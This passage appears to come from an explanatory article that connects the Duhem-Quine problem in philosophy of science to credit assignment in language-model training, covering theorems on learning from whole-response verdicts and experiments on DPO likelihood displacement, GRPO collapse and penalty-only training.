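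In the last two rows the refutation alone would ruin the theory, and the full calculation ruins the auxiliary assumption instead.

Fitelson and Waterman argued in 2005 that Strevens had oversimplified the problem, because the formula rests on a much stronger idealization than it appears to. It gives the right final probability for $h$ only if the observation is as likely when $h$ is true and $a$ is false as when $h$ is false. It is right about both $h$ and $a$ only if the observation is equally likely whether $h$ alone is false, $a$ alone is false, or both are. In the moon example, these likelihoods differ by a factor of 50. They will often differ for rejections too, since a traveler who overlooks a false claim about fitness may still notice an insult.

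Strevens replied that Fitelson and Waterman had misunderstood his aims. He meant the formula to measure only the effect of the refutation, not the other effects of the evidence. That seems a fair defense of the formula. But a developer wants to know which part of a response was probably at fault, all things considered, and for that purpose Fitelson and Waterman's point matters more.

### Sober's likelihood argument

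Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, objects to the priors. A Bayesian treatment of Uranus's orbit needs the probability that Newton's theory is true if there are seven planets, and nobody knows how to measure it. One can use a personal degree of belief, but then the result gives other people no reason to assign blame the same way.

His alternative uses only likelihoods. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observation, which is different from the probability that the hypothesis is true. If one hypothesis makes the observation ten times as probable as another does, the observation favors the first hypothesis by ten to one.

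Sober aims this at holism, which he divides into two kinds:

- Nondistributive holism holds that evidence supports or undermines only whole combinations of assumptions, never the individual members.
- Distributive holism allows that evidence can affect the members, but insists that it affects them all in the same way. In a weaker version all of them gain support or all lose it, and in a stronger version they do so to the same degree.

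Both kinds say that evidence can never bear differently on a hypothesis and on its auxiliary assumptions, so one counterexample is enough to refute them. The example concerns a man called Newman, who takes a tuberculosis test. Two companies make test kits, one in Madison and one in Middleton. Each has tried its kit on 1,000 people known to have the disease and 1,000 known not to. Newman tests positive, and we don't know which kit he used. The probabilities of a positive result are:

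| | Madison kit | Middleton kit |
|---|---|---|
| Newman has tuberculosis | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Newman does not have tuberculosis | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Suppose the hypothesis is that Newman is healthy, and the auxiliary assumption is that the test kit came from Madison. Together they predict a negative result with probability 0.998, but the result is positive. If the kit came from Madison, the positive result favors tuberculosis by 997 to 2, or about 500 to 1. If it came from Middleton, the ratio is 990 to 5, or about 200 to 1. The result is therefore strong evidence against the hypothesis wherever the kit came from.

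The result provides almost no evidence about the kit. If Newman is ill, it favors Madison by a negligible 997 to 990. If he is healthy, it favors Middleton by 5 to 2. Since we don't know whether he is ill, we can't say which of the two it favors. The same failed prediction is strong evidence against one member of the pair and no clear evidence against the other, so holism is false as a general claim.

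The example is artificial, because people usually know which test they are using. Sober therefore adds a version in which the kit certainly came from Madison but its error rates are only estimates. Newman's result should then change the estimates only a little, because he is one person added to 2,000. His result favors tuberculosis by at least 300 to one, and favors revised error rates over the old ones by at most 1.5 to one. Galileo similarly first tested his telescope on the flags of distant ships and the inscriptions on buildings, where he could check its accuracy. His later observations of Jupiter were strong evidence about moons and very weak evidence about the telescope.

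A developer could calibrate raters in much the same way, by showing them answers with faults planted on purpose and counting how often they reject each combination. Here is an invented set of rejection rates for answers about altitude:

| | Civil tone | Condescending tone |
|---|---|---|
| All claims true | 5% | 60% |
| One claim false | 10% | 65% |

A rater now rejects a new answer that nobody at the company has read. If all the answer's claims are true, a rejection is 12 times as likely when the tone is condescending as when it is civil. If one claim is false, it is 6.5 times as likely. A false claim makes a rejection only twice as likely if the tone is civil, and about 1.1 times as likely if it is condescending. The rejection is therefore good evidence of a bad tone but poor evidence of an error. The developer can conclude this without knowing how common either fault is.

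If the raters had instead rejected 60% of the answers that were merely false, the table would be symmetrical and a rejection wouldn't help us choose between the two faults. Sober accepts that holism is right about some cases of this sort, but he thinks they are rare in science. Suppose a surveyor measures a triangle and finds that its angles add up to more than 180 degrees. Space may be curved, or it may be flat with some universal force distorting the instruments. If both explanations make the reading equally likely, the reading isn't evidence for one over the other.

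Likelihoods are also hard to calculate when a hypothesis is vague. "The tone was wrong" could mean that the answer was condescending, gushing or cold, and raters may reject these at different rates. The likelihood of the vague hypothesis is an average over the specific ones, weighted by how common each is, so calculating it again requires priors. Sober turns to model selection for problems like this. One standard tool, the Akaike information criterion, estimates how well a model will predict new data by scoring its fit to the existing data and subtracting a penalty for each adjustable parameter. The scores can also strongly favor one hypothesis while leaving the auxiliary assumptions undecided.

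### Mayo's severe tests

Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, argues that scientists often solve Duhem's problem by running more tests. She calls the calculation about the moon a "homework problem" because we already know that astronomers blamed the tides, and the exercise is to find probabilities that give this answer. Someone who swapped the roles of the theory and the assumption throughout would blame Newton's theory by the same reasoning. So the calculation describes an opinion about where the fault lies but gives no grounds for it.

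This criticism is strongest against the factor of 50. Exchanging the priors alone did not shift the blame, so to shift it a critic must also exchange the other probabilities, which came from an estimate of what nineteenth-century astronomers would have bet on theories that were mostly never written down. Hartmann (2024), who defends Bayesian methods for analyzing scientific reasoning, also has doubts about this solution as a reconstruction of history.

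Mayo accepts Duhem's comparison of the physicist to a doctor but draws the opposite conclusion from it. A doctor who suspects strep throat can run a strep test without listing every other cause of a sore throat or deciding how probable each one is. Scientists can likewise test each assumption behind a failed prediction separately.

These tests have to be severe. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the result fits it and the test would very probably have given a worse fit had the hypothesis been false. The second condition rules out a common kind of excuse. Suppose a researcher is convinced that a substance causes lung cancer, but finds no more cancer among people exposed to it than among others. The researcher searches the data, discovers that the exposed group took more vitamins, and concludes that the vitamins canceled out the harm. This explanation fits the data, but a determined search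 would probably have turned up some such excuse even if the substance were harmless, so the fit is very weak evidence for it.

Developers can make the same mistake when they reread a rejected response to find out what was wrong with it. Most long responses contain something to dislike, so a developer looking for a fault would probably have found one even if the traveler had rejected an excellent answer by accident.

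Mayo's main example is the solar eclipse of 1919. Einstein's theory predicted that starlight passing near the sun would bend twice as much as Newton's theory predicted, and the observations favored Einstein. Newton's defenders accepted that the bending was real but proposed other causes for it. One was that the moon's shadow had cooled the air, which then acted as a lens. Critics answered that this effect would be far too small without a sharp drop in temperature, which nobody had recorded. The physicist Oliver Lodge favored an explanation involving the ether, a substance that he believed let him communicate with his dead son. Lodge believed very strongly in Newton's physics, and by the Bayesian reasoning above, that belief would have justified him in blaming some factor other than Newton's theory. Nobody in the debate counted his belief as evidence, and Mayo thinks they were right not to.

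The same expeditions also produced a result against Einstein. One set of photographic plates, from Sobral in Brazil, showed only the smaller bending. Arthur Eddington, a supporter of Einstein, blamed the instrument, and this time the excuse held up. On the night they developed the plates, the observers had already noted a serious change of focus, which they attributed to the sun's heat expanding the mirror unevenly. To use the plates, astronomers needed to know the change of focus to within 0.03 millimeters, and they didn't. Newton's supporters had every reason to challenge this argument but could not fault it.

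In the earlier *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, Mayo (1996) distinguishes between having positive evidence that an auxiliary assumption is false and merely lacking good evidence that it is true. From the moon's motion alone, astronomers lacked good evidence for the assumption about tides, so they could conclude only that they had no case against Newton yet. Assigning that assumption a probability of 0.003 wrongly implies that they had positive evidence against it. On this view, it is acceptable to leave the blame unassigned until someone has run the right test.

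One difficulty is that every extra test has its own auxiliary assumptions. Mayo answers that scientists usually understand their instruments and the instruments' common errors much better than the theory in question, which seems right for telescopes and mirrors. A second difficulty is that people can only test the assumptions they have thought of. Dietrich and Honenberger describe a case from 1905, when Lucien Cuénot crossed yellow mice and got about 2.55 yellow offspring for every one of another color. Mendel's theory of inheritance predicted three to one. Cuénot and Thomas Hunt Morgan each proposed changing an explicit part of the theory. W. E. Castle and C. C. Little instead noticed the unstated assumption that all the embryos survive. They suggested that embryos with the yellow factor from both parents died, and the litters were indeed smaller than usual.

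### What a developer would need

Bayesian methods need justified priors, which are easier to get for responses than for theories of gravity. Both critics of the Bayesian approach allow a prior when the case is a random draw from a known population, and a response can be such a draw. If fact-checkers examined a sample of the model's statements about fitness and altitude and found 40% of them false, the figure of 0.6 used earlier would be a measurement. But a developer would need a separate measurement for every kind of passage and every attribute that might be at fault, and would have to repeat the work as training changed the model. Unless people reject all faulty responses at the same rate, the developer would also need to know how likely each fault is to cause a rejection.

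The likelihood approach doesn't need the priors, but it does need those rejection rates for every combination of faults, and each additional fault doubles the number of combinations. The rates may also differ between raters, and between paid raters and users like the traveler.

Severe testing needs neither, but it needs further work on the response. Someone has to check the sentence about fitness against a medical source, ask the traveler what bothered her, or show people controlled pairs of answers that differ in a single quality. This is the most convincing way to establish a fault, and it is practical for a sample of responses. It is too expensive for every rejection in a large dataset unless automatic checkers do most of the testing, and then someone has to measure the checkers' error rates.

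The training methods described earlier use none of this information. None of these philosophers was writing about language models, but a uniform penalty on tokens works the way evidence must work under distributive holism. It applies the verdict on the whole response to every part with the same sign and weight, even though, by Strevens's formula, the sentence about fitness was four times as likely to be faulty as the advice about alcohol.

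## Mathematical results on learning from whole-response verdicts

A developer without priors, rejection rates or fact-checkers still has other verdicts to work with. One verdict can't locate a fault, but many verdicts on overlapping responses sometimes can. Suppose travelers give each answer a numerical score, and the score is the sum of the merits of its parts. This is an additive verdict. Three answers combine three passages in different ways:

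- The advice about alcohol and the sentence about fitness score −1.
- The advice about alcohol and the Inca history score 2.
- The sentence about fitness and the Inca history score −5.

The three scores together determine what each passage is worth, though no single score does. They give three equations with three unknowns, and the only solution is +3 for the advice, −4 for the sentence about fitness and −1 for the history. This method works because the answers combine the passages differently, so it can't separate passages that always occur together, like the false claim and the sneer in the earlier example.

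### Step scores from totals

Real scores are noisy, so the equations won't have an exact solution. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, studied a learner that takes a series of steps and then sees only the sum of their scores. In one of their examples, a person could rate a self-driving car's whole drive but might refuse to rate every maneuver. They estimated the step scores by least squares, choosing the values that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and reported totals.

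Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved how well this works on a fixed collection of $n$ scored responses. Let each response have $H$ steps. At step $h$ the model is in a situation $s_h$, such as the prompt and the response so far, and makes a choice $a_h$. The fitted scores are

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h^i, a_h^i) - R_i \Big)^2,$$

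where $R_i$ is the total for response $i$ and $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of candidate scoring functions that must include the true one. The developer can then train a new model on $\hat r$ as if someone had scored every step.

The new model will write different responses, and the fitted scores may be wrong about those. The guarantee therefore depends on coverage, meaning how well the data represent what the new model does. For every choice in every situation, divide how often the new model makes it by how often it occurs in the data, and let $C$ be the largest of these ratios. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average total of a new model $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the average that the fitted scores predict. If totals lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

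$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant. Halving the error requires four times as many responses. If the number of steps doubles and $C$ stays the same, reaching the same error requires eight times as many.

Many earlier bounds used a stricter kind of coverage that compares whole responses instead of single choices. Suppose a response involves 20 choices between two options, and the data contain every combination equally often. Each option appears in half the responses, so $C$ is at most 2. But a model that always writes one particular response writes it $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as often as it appears in the data.

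Covering single choices is enough, which is surprising because errors in the fitted scores can cancel. The fit might score every opening two points too high and every ending two points too low, and all the totals would still be right. That error is harmless because it also cancels in whatever the new model writes. An error would be harmful if it made some openings' scores too high and others' too low. But when several openings lead to the same situation and several endings follow from it, the errors can cancel in every combination only if all those openings have the same error and all the endings have the opposite error.

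The guarantee therefore covers the total scores of new responses but not the scores of individual steps. A developer could train a better model this way without finding out which sentence was at fault.

The argument is seriously limited for text because it requires different openings to reach the same situation, which never happens if the situation includes every earlier word. Jia and colleagues note that coverage of single choices then amounts to coverage of whole responses, so the million-fold ratio applies again. To benefit from the theorem, a developer needs a coarser description of the situation, for example one in which the value of advice about alcohol doesn't depend on the exact wording of the previous paragraph.

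Comparisons can replace numerical scores, but when Jia and colleagues fit step scores to them with the Bradley–Terry formula, the error bound grows by a factor of $V e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible total. A comparison carries little information when one response is much better than the other. A response that is five points better wins 99.3% of the time and one that is ten points better wins 99.995%, so distinguishing the two gaps takes hundreds of comparisons. A similar bound applies to direct preference optimization, whose score for a response is already a sum with one term per token.

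### The price of seeing only totals

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determined almost exactly how many responses a learner needs when verdicts are additive. If each of the $H$ steps scores between 0 and 1, a learner can get within $\varepsilon$ points of the best average total using on the order of $H^4 C/\varepsilon^2$ responses, ignoring logarithmic factors. For some problems with $C$ no larger than 2, every method needs at least on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ responses.

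An earlier lower bound for learners that see every step's score is of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps. Ren and Xie therefore conclude that seeing only the total score adds one factor of $H$, or roughly 20 for a response with 20 steps. In their hardest cases, the learner has two options at each step and knows exactly what follows from each, so the extra factor comes entirely from adding the step scores together.

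The $H^4$ is not directly comparable to the $H^3$ that follows from the earlier theorem, because totals in that theorem ran only up to 1. If $\varepsilon$ is a fraction of the largest possible total, the new figure is of order $H^2/\varepsilon^2$, which grows more slowly with $H$ than the earlier one.

### All-success verdicts

Learning takes far more responses with all-success verdicts, where one faulty part means rejection. Ren and Xie prove that it can require on the order of $2^H$ responses. Similarly, a combination lock with 20 on-off switches opens only when all 20 are right, so a random setting has about one chance in a million of opening it. A failed attempt rules out one combination but reveals almost nothing about any particular switch. If a light came on beside each correct switch, one attempt would reveal the whole combination.

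In their theorem, the data include each correct step at least half the time, which is good coverage by the usual standards. Even so, for any method that learns from $n$ labeled responses, there are problems where its expected success rate falls short of the best possible by at least

$$\tfrac14\big(1 - n \cdot 2^{1-H}\big).$$

Getting this shortfall below 1/8 takes at least $2^{H-2}$ responses, which is 262,144 for 20 steps and about 268 million for 30.

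Rules other than adding and all-success fall between those two in difficulty. Ren and Xie define two coefficients that identify manageable cases. One, $\kappa$, compares how much two sets of step scores differ with how much the resulting verdicts differ. It is very large for the lock, because nearly every change to a switch leaves the lock shut.

### A response with 20 parts

The prospects for learning are much better when the model is already good. Suppose a response has 20 parts, each independently sound with probability 0.95, and the traveler accepts it only if every part is sound. She accepts $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, of responses. By Strevens's formula, a rejection raises the chance that a given part is faulty from 5% to only 0.05/0.64, or 7.8%. An acceptance lowers that chance to zero for all 20 parts. The average rejected response has 1.6 faulty parts, so a uniform penalty also falls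 on 18.4 sound ones.

Suppose she instead gives one point for each sound part. A score of 18 means that exactly two of the 20 parts are faulty, so each part has a 10% chance of being faulty. The score doesn't show which two, but it distinguishes a response with one fault from a response with five, both of which would be rejected under the all-success rule.

Under either rule, finding the fault takes more than one response. Suppose the model has two versions of one sentence, one sound and one false, while the other 19 parts vary independently. The table shows roughly how many responses with each version a developer needs to tell the versions apart. For all-success verdicts, this is the number that gives the sound version a 95% chance of at least one acceptance. For additive scores, it is the number at which the one-point gap between the averages is twice its standard error.

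| Chance that each other part is sound | Acceptance rate with the sound version | Responses needed, all-success | Responses needed, additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 83% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 38% | 7 | 8 |
| 0.80 | 1.4% | 207 | 25 |
| 0.50 | 0.0002% | 1.6 million | 38 |

The last row is the combination lock case. A good model avoids this problem because the rest of its response is usually sound, so the verdict often depends on the sentence in question. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) benefits from this because it learns from the current model's own responses. But a low fault rate isn't enough if responses are long. With 100 parts and the same 5% fault rate, responses have five faults on average, and the traveler accepts only 0.6% of responses.

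*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026), a study of inspection in factories and AI reasoning, finds a similar effect on training. If each of $H$ steps is right with probability $p$, a small increase in $p$ raises the average number of right steps by $H$ times that increase. It raises the chance of complete success by only $p^{H-1}$ times as much. This factor is 0.006 for 100 steps at 95% accuracy, so training for complete success makes little progress at first, but the factor approaches 1 as the model improves.

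Emadi suggests training on the additive objective first and shifting toward the all-success objective later. If a single error ruins the result, staying with the additive objective would be a mistake, because a model with 99% accuracy per step gets 99 out of 100 steps right on average but gets all 100 right only 37% of the time.

### Early steps

Some steps are hard to evaluate because they come early. Emadi considers processes in which the verdict depends only on the final state, such as a chain of reasoning judged by its answer. Suppose a solution is either on or off track, and each step has a 5% chance of switching it to the other. Each step preserves a fraction $\eta = (1 - 2 \times 0.05)^2 = 0.81$ of the statistical difference between a good and a bad earlier step. After 20 more steps, only $0.81^{20}$, or about 1.5%, of that difference remains.

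The number of verdicts needed to judge a step therefore grows exponentially with its distance from the end. With $n$ verdicts, a learner can't reliably judge steps further back than about

$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)},$$

where $\Delta^2$ measures how much the two possibilities differ right after the step. Emadi calls this distance the critical horizon. With a million verdicts and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, it is about 110 steps if $\eta$ is 0.9, but only 32 if $\eta$ is 0.7. Doubling the number of verdicts adds fewer than seven steps even in the first case.

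This result applies better to mathematical reasoning than to the Cusco answer. The traveler reads the response itself, and an insult in the first sentence may still annoy her at the end. The later sentences need not obscure the evidence, so $\eta$ can be close to 1 in that case.

Developers can also score individual steps by restarting a response from the middle. They let the model finish the response many times from just before a step and many times from just after it, then compare the average outcomes. Jia and colleagues prove that the change in expected outcome is a valid step score, whichever model writes the continuations. The expected outcome alone is not a valid score, because training on it can produce a worse model. Restarting is practical when a program checks the answers, but human raters can't judge thousands of continuations for every response.

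### Learners that collect their own data

The theorems about totals and all-success verdicts assume a fixed dataset. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, instead studied learners that choose what to try next. If one dataset could cover everything the candidate models might do, these learners need on the order of $C_{\text{cov}} H^3/\varepsilon^2$ responses, times a factor for the complexity of the candidate scoring functions. Here $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how hard that coverage is. This is close to the number of responses that learners with step scores need.

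They also constructed a two-step problem that is much harder to learn from totals alone. Its score functions have $d$ adjustable features. A learner that sees both step scores needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, while one that sees only the total needs exponentially many in $d$. They showed that the second learner faces a known search problem in which the score stays flat until the learner gets close to a hidden target.

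Chen and colleagues found another danger in fitting a reward model first and then using it to decide what to explore. In the worst case, the learner keeps collecting responses that can never correct the reward model. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting the reward model together with its predictions of future scores. Developers commonly train the reward model separately, so they have reason to collect new verdicts as the language model changes.

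### Why the results are compatible

The exponential results are consistent with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, which requires additive verdicts and good coverage. The theorem doesn't apply to the combination lock, despite its good coverage, because the verdict is not additive. The two-step problem has an additive verdict but too many possible choices for any dataset of reasonable size to cover well. A learner with step scores can still solve it because the scoring functions have a simple form. Emadi explains that the theorem doesn't apply to the critical horizon either, because the coverage ratio there grows exponentially with the number of steps.

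The penalty is smaller under other assumptions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates that training a model to check chains of $n$ steps takes about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels, or about 6.7 times as many for 20 steps. The estimate relies on a condition called chain non-redundancy, so the ratio may not hold in general.

Jia and colleagues conclude that if step labels work better in practice, the cause is probably the training algorithms rather than a lack of information in the totals. This conclusion is reasonable where their assumptions hold, but it also means that their guarantee doesn't automatically extend to methods that never estimate step scores, such as GRPO. GRPO works much like an older method called REINFORCE, which Efroni and colleagues point out can need exponentially many samples when good behavior is hard to find by chance.

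### Step-level knowledge from whole-response labels

A model with some knowledge of the subject can sometimes locate errors after training on overall verdicts alone. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to check mathematical solutions. The model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step right or wrong, and then judges the whole solution. It earns a reward only if the overall judgment is correct, and GRPO applies this reward to every token, including the unchecked step labels.

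The step labels improved anyway. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, if there is one. A model with 4 billion parameters rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 after training on about 3,200 labeled solutions. Two earlier methods that also used only whole-solution labels reached 45.3 and 41.5, even with 197,000 solutions and a closely related model. Written reasoning made the difference, since in a comparison on that related model, training added 13.9 points with the reasoning and 0.7 without it.

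The likely explanation is that training reinforces careful checking, because a model that spots the wrong step is more likely to judge the solution correctly. The model had already learned algebra, so it didn't have to learn it from the labels.

Fan and colleagues support this with an inequality from information theory. Let $Y$ be the true step labels, $D$ the true overall verdict, $R$ the model's internal state before it starts reasoning, and $Z$ its written reasoning. Then

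$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

The left side is the information that the reasoning adds about the steps. On the right, $H$ stands for uncertainty. The first term is how uncertain the verdict is before the reasoning, the second depends on the model's error rate $P_e$, and the third is how uncertain the verdict remains once the step labels are known. Suppose the verdict starts as a coin toss (1 bit), the model errs 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the step labels fully determine the verdict (0 bits). The reasoning must then add at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps.

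This guarantee is weak because the right side of the inequality can never exceed one bit, and a model could supply that much by detecting that some step is wrong without identifying which. Identifying the first wrong step out of 20, or reporting that there is none, can take up to 4.4 bits. The evidence that these models locate errors comes from the experiments.

The inequality helps explain when the method should fail. The model may find a shortcut to the verdict that doesn't involve checking steps, training may not improve its verdicts, or the steps may not determine the outcome. Fan and colleagues add that a model may be bad at reasoning step by step. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at overall verdicts, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. It had apparently learned to predict that a solution was wrong without locating the error.

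The gains were also smaller on tasks where models use tools over several turns, with average accuracy at finding the first error rising by 2.5 to 5.4 points. Fan and colleagues suggest that models often fail these tasks because of something they never did, so there is no wrong step to find. The same difficulty arises when a traveler rejects an answer because it doesn't mention coca leaves.

### What human verdicts change

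The additive theory can still hold when the label is a single bit, such as a thumbs-down. Ren and Xie require only that the label be right on average, so a thumbs-up would meet this requirement if its probability rose in proportion to the response's total merit. People are unlikely to judge this way. A traveler may tolerate small faults until she loses patience, and when a response is far from that point, no single part affects her verdict much. One bit also limits what she can convey about any one response. In the 20-part example, identifying the faulty parts takes 5.7 bits on average, but her verdict carries only 0.94.

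Raters also make mistakes. In the earlier example, travelers reject 10% of sound responses and 80% of faulty ones. At those rates, rejecting a 20-part response raises the chance that a given part is faulty from 5% to 7.3%, and accepting it lowers that chance to 2.2% rather than to zero. To tell the two versions apart, the developer has to compare acceptance rates of 46% and 20%, which takes about 24 responses with each version instead of 7.

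More data can average out random mistakes, but not differences in raters' standards. The theorems assume that all the verdicts come from one fixed set of true scores. If half the raters like Inca history and the other half dislike it equally, least squares gives it a score near zero, which matches neither group. Standards can also change while people are giving feedback. Efroni and colleagues mention that users may become more negative about an interface as repeated requests for ratings make them impatient.

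Finally, the parts of a response interact. The traveler who would happily read any four good paragraphs but rejects seven isn't adding up the merits of separate paragraphs. The values can be made to add up again if each paragraph's value depends on everything before it, so that the fifth scores badly because four came first. But the same preceding text almost never recurs, so the developer again needs data that covers whole responses. Making the value depend only on the paragraph and the length so far would solve the problem here, but the developer would have to know in advance that length was what mattered.

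## Experiments on penalizing every token of a rejected response

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) lower the probability of the good text in a rejected response along with the faulty text. This could be harmless, because training raises the probability of the same good text wherever it appears in an accepted response. Since 2024, researchers have measured how much these increases offset the decreases.

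### Likelihood displacement

Developers use DPO to make winning responses more likely and losing ones less likely, but its loss depends only on the gap between their log-probabilities. Suppose the winner's log-probability falls from −10 to −12 while the loser's falls from −11 to −16. The gap grows from 1 to 4, so the loss decreases, even though the model is now only about a seventh as likely to write the winning response.

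Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It occurs when good responses become less probable during training meant to lower only the probability of bad ones. Other researchers had already noticed it and attributed it to complications such as long responses or large datasets, so Razin and colleagues tested the simplest case they could. They gave a model one statement to agree or disagree with in a single token, and trained it to prefer one token over another. The preferred token's probability fell in every setup, by between 0.21 and 0.96 at the worst point.

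When training lowers the probability of some tokens, the probability of others must rise. Training a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and sharply raised that of "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised that of other tokens, including "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

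To pick the next token, a model represents the text so far as a list of numbers. It has another list for each possible token, and it scores a token by multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the products. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the representation of the text in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never".

Here is an invented example with two entries, the first for negative meaning and the second for emphasis. Let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (1.2, 1) and "Yes" (−1, 0). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−0.2, −1). One step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −1.24, of "No" by −0.2 and of "Yes" by +0.2. "No" has gained about one point on "Never", as intended, but both have lost ground to "Yes". The two negative answers have so much meaning in common that subtracting one from the other removes nearly all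 of it. (Training also changes the tokens' own lists, which this example ignores.)

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's internal representations over the tokens of the winner, and $H_l$ the same sum for the loser. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2,$$

where the angle brackets multiply matching entries and add them up. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. They sorted a preference dataset by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more probability its winners lost. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the losses.

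Razin and colleagues took models that already refused most dangerous requests and tried to train them to refuse more often. Each model wrote two responses to each request, and refusals were ranked above non-refusals. For over 70% of requests, both responses were refusals, so a reward model chose which one to prefer. Penalizing the rejected refusals made the models less likely to refuse at all. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4% of the training requests before training and 33.4% after, while Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

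Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a term that directly reinforces the preferred response also raised refusal rates, but by less. Razin and colleagues note that DPO usually works well for general instruction following, so displacement may often be harmless there.

Two Cusco answers that differ only in tone would be ideal for learning whether the traveler minds condescension, but they may be risky to train on if the model represents them very similarly.

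### Nearly correct answers

Deng and colleagues looked for the same effect in GRPO, using mathematics problems. A model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and they kept the problems with both right and wrong solutions. For each of these problems, they made a single GRPO update and measured how much more likely the right solutions had become. They reset the model before the next problem, so each change resulted from only one group of solutions.

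For many problems, the right solutions became only slightly more likely, and for some they became less likely. When Deng and colleagues repeated the test with all penalties set to zero, the gains were much larger, often several times as large. So the penalties on wrong solutions were canceling much of the reinforcement of right ones.

The worst cases were problems whose wrong solutions were nearly correct. One problem was to count the numbers below 30 that are both odd and prime. The answer is nine, but one solution gave eight because its list of odd numbers omitted 29. The rest was correct, including the list of primes and the plan to find the overlap. Other solutions reached the right answer and failed only because of its format.

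Deng and colleagues propose penalizing such text less. They score each token in a wrong solution by how much penalizing it would lower the probability of the right solutions, which they estimate from the similarity of the model's internal representations. In the example, words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" score high. Tokens that score above a threshold get a reduced penalty or none. Exempting these tokens made the right solutions more likely on every problem tested, while exempting the same number of random tokens helped only modestly.

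The effect on accuracy was smaller. These are average percentages over five mathematics tests:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with selective penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

Some of these gains depend on very few questions. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, and solving one more of them accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.8 points that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained. But the changes were all improvements, and training the same model on harder problems gave a gain of 1.8 points.

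Penalties do a lot of damage, but when Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without them, average accuracy was 1.3 points lower than with ordinary GRPO. Half of that difference comes from a single question, so the result is weak evidence that penalties are necessary. It does show that making correct solutions more likely in one update doesn't necessarily make the trained model more accurate.

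### Search agents

The damage can be far worse when a response includes several actions. A follow-up paper, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, December 2025), examined models that answer questions by writing a search query, reading the results, and then searching again or answering. GRPO training of these models often collapses, meaning that their scores suddenly drop to zero.

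They found that the correct responses had started losing probability long before the collapse. In one run the decline began around step 60, while scores were still rising. It accelerated after about step 120, when a single update made the correct responses less likely for more than half of the questions tested. The model became less confident in everything it wrote, which made the penalties more disruptive. That disruption lowered its confidence further, until it produced nonsense.

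The shared text here is the first search. By step 140, about 60% of wrong responses began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a right response's search. The model had learned to search well and was making its mistakes later, but training still penalized the good search whenever the response was wrong.

Their remedy adds a penalty whenever an update lowers the probability of an action in a response that scored at least average. The penalty applies only to the tokens that became less likely. The remedy stopped the collapse in all four models they tested. The 7-billion-parameter base model answered 48.0% of questions correctly on average over seven datasets, compared with 35.0% for the best GRPO version saved before its collapse. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is less prone to collapse and reached 43.1%.

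This remedy limits how much the penalty can damage good responses but doesn't identify what was wrong with a rejected one. It still beat several methods that score individual steps.

### Training on penalties alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested reinforcement and penalties separately. They trained one copy of a model only on its right solutions to mathematics problems, reinforcing every token, and another only on its wrong solutions, penalizing every token. If a uniform penalty mostly made the model less likely to write sound text, the second copy should have got worse.

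Qwen3-4B improved when trained on penalties alone. It solved 94.0% of problems on a standard mathematics test on the first attempt, compared with 93.9% after GRPO. Training only on right solutions didn't help this model. It raised the first-attempt accuracy of another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but made its solutions less varied, and with more than eight attempts at each problem, the model solved fewer problems than before training. The copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on penalties did at least as well as the original model, even with 256 attempts.

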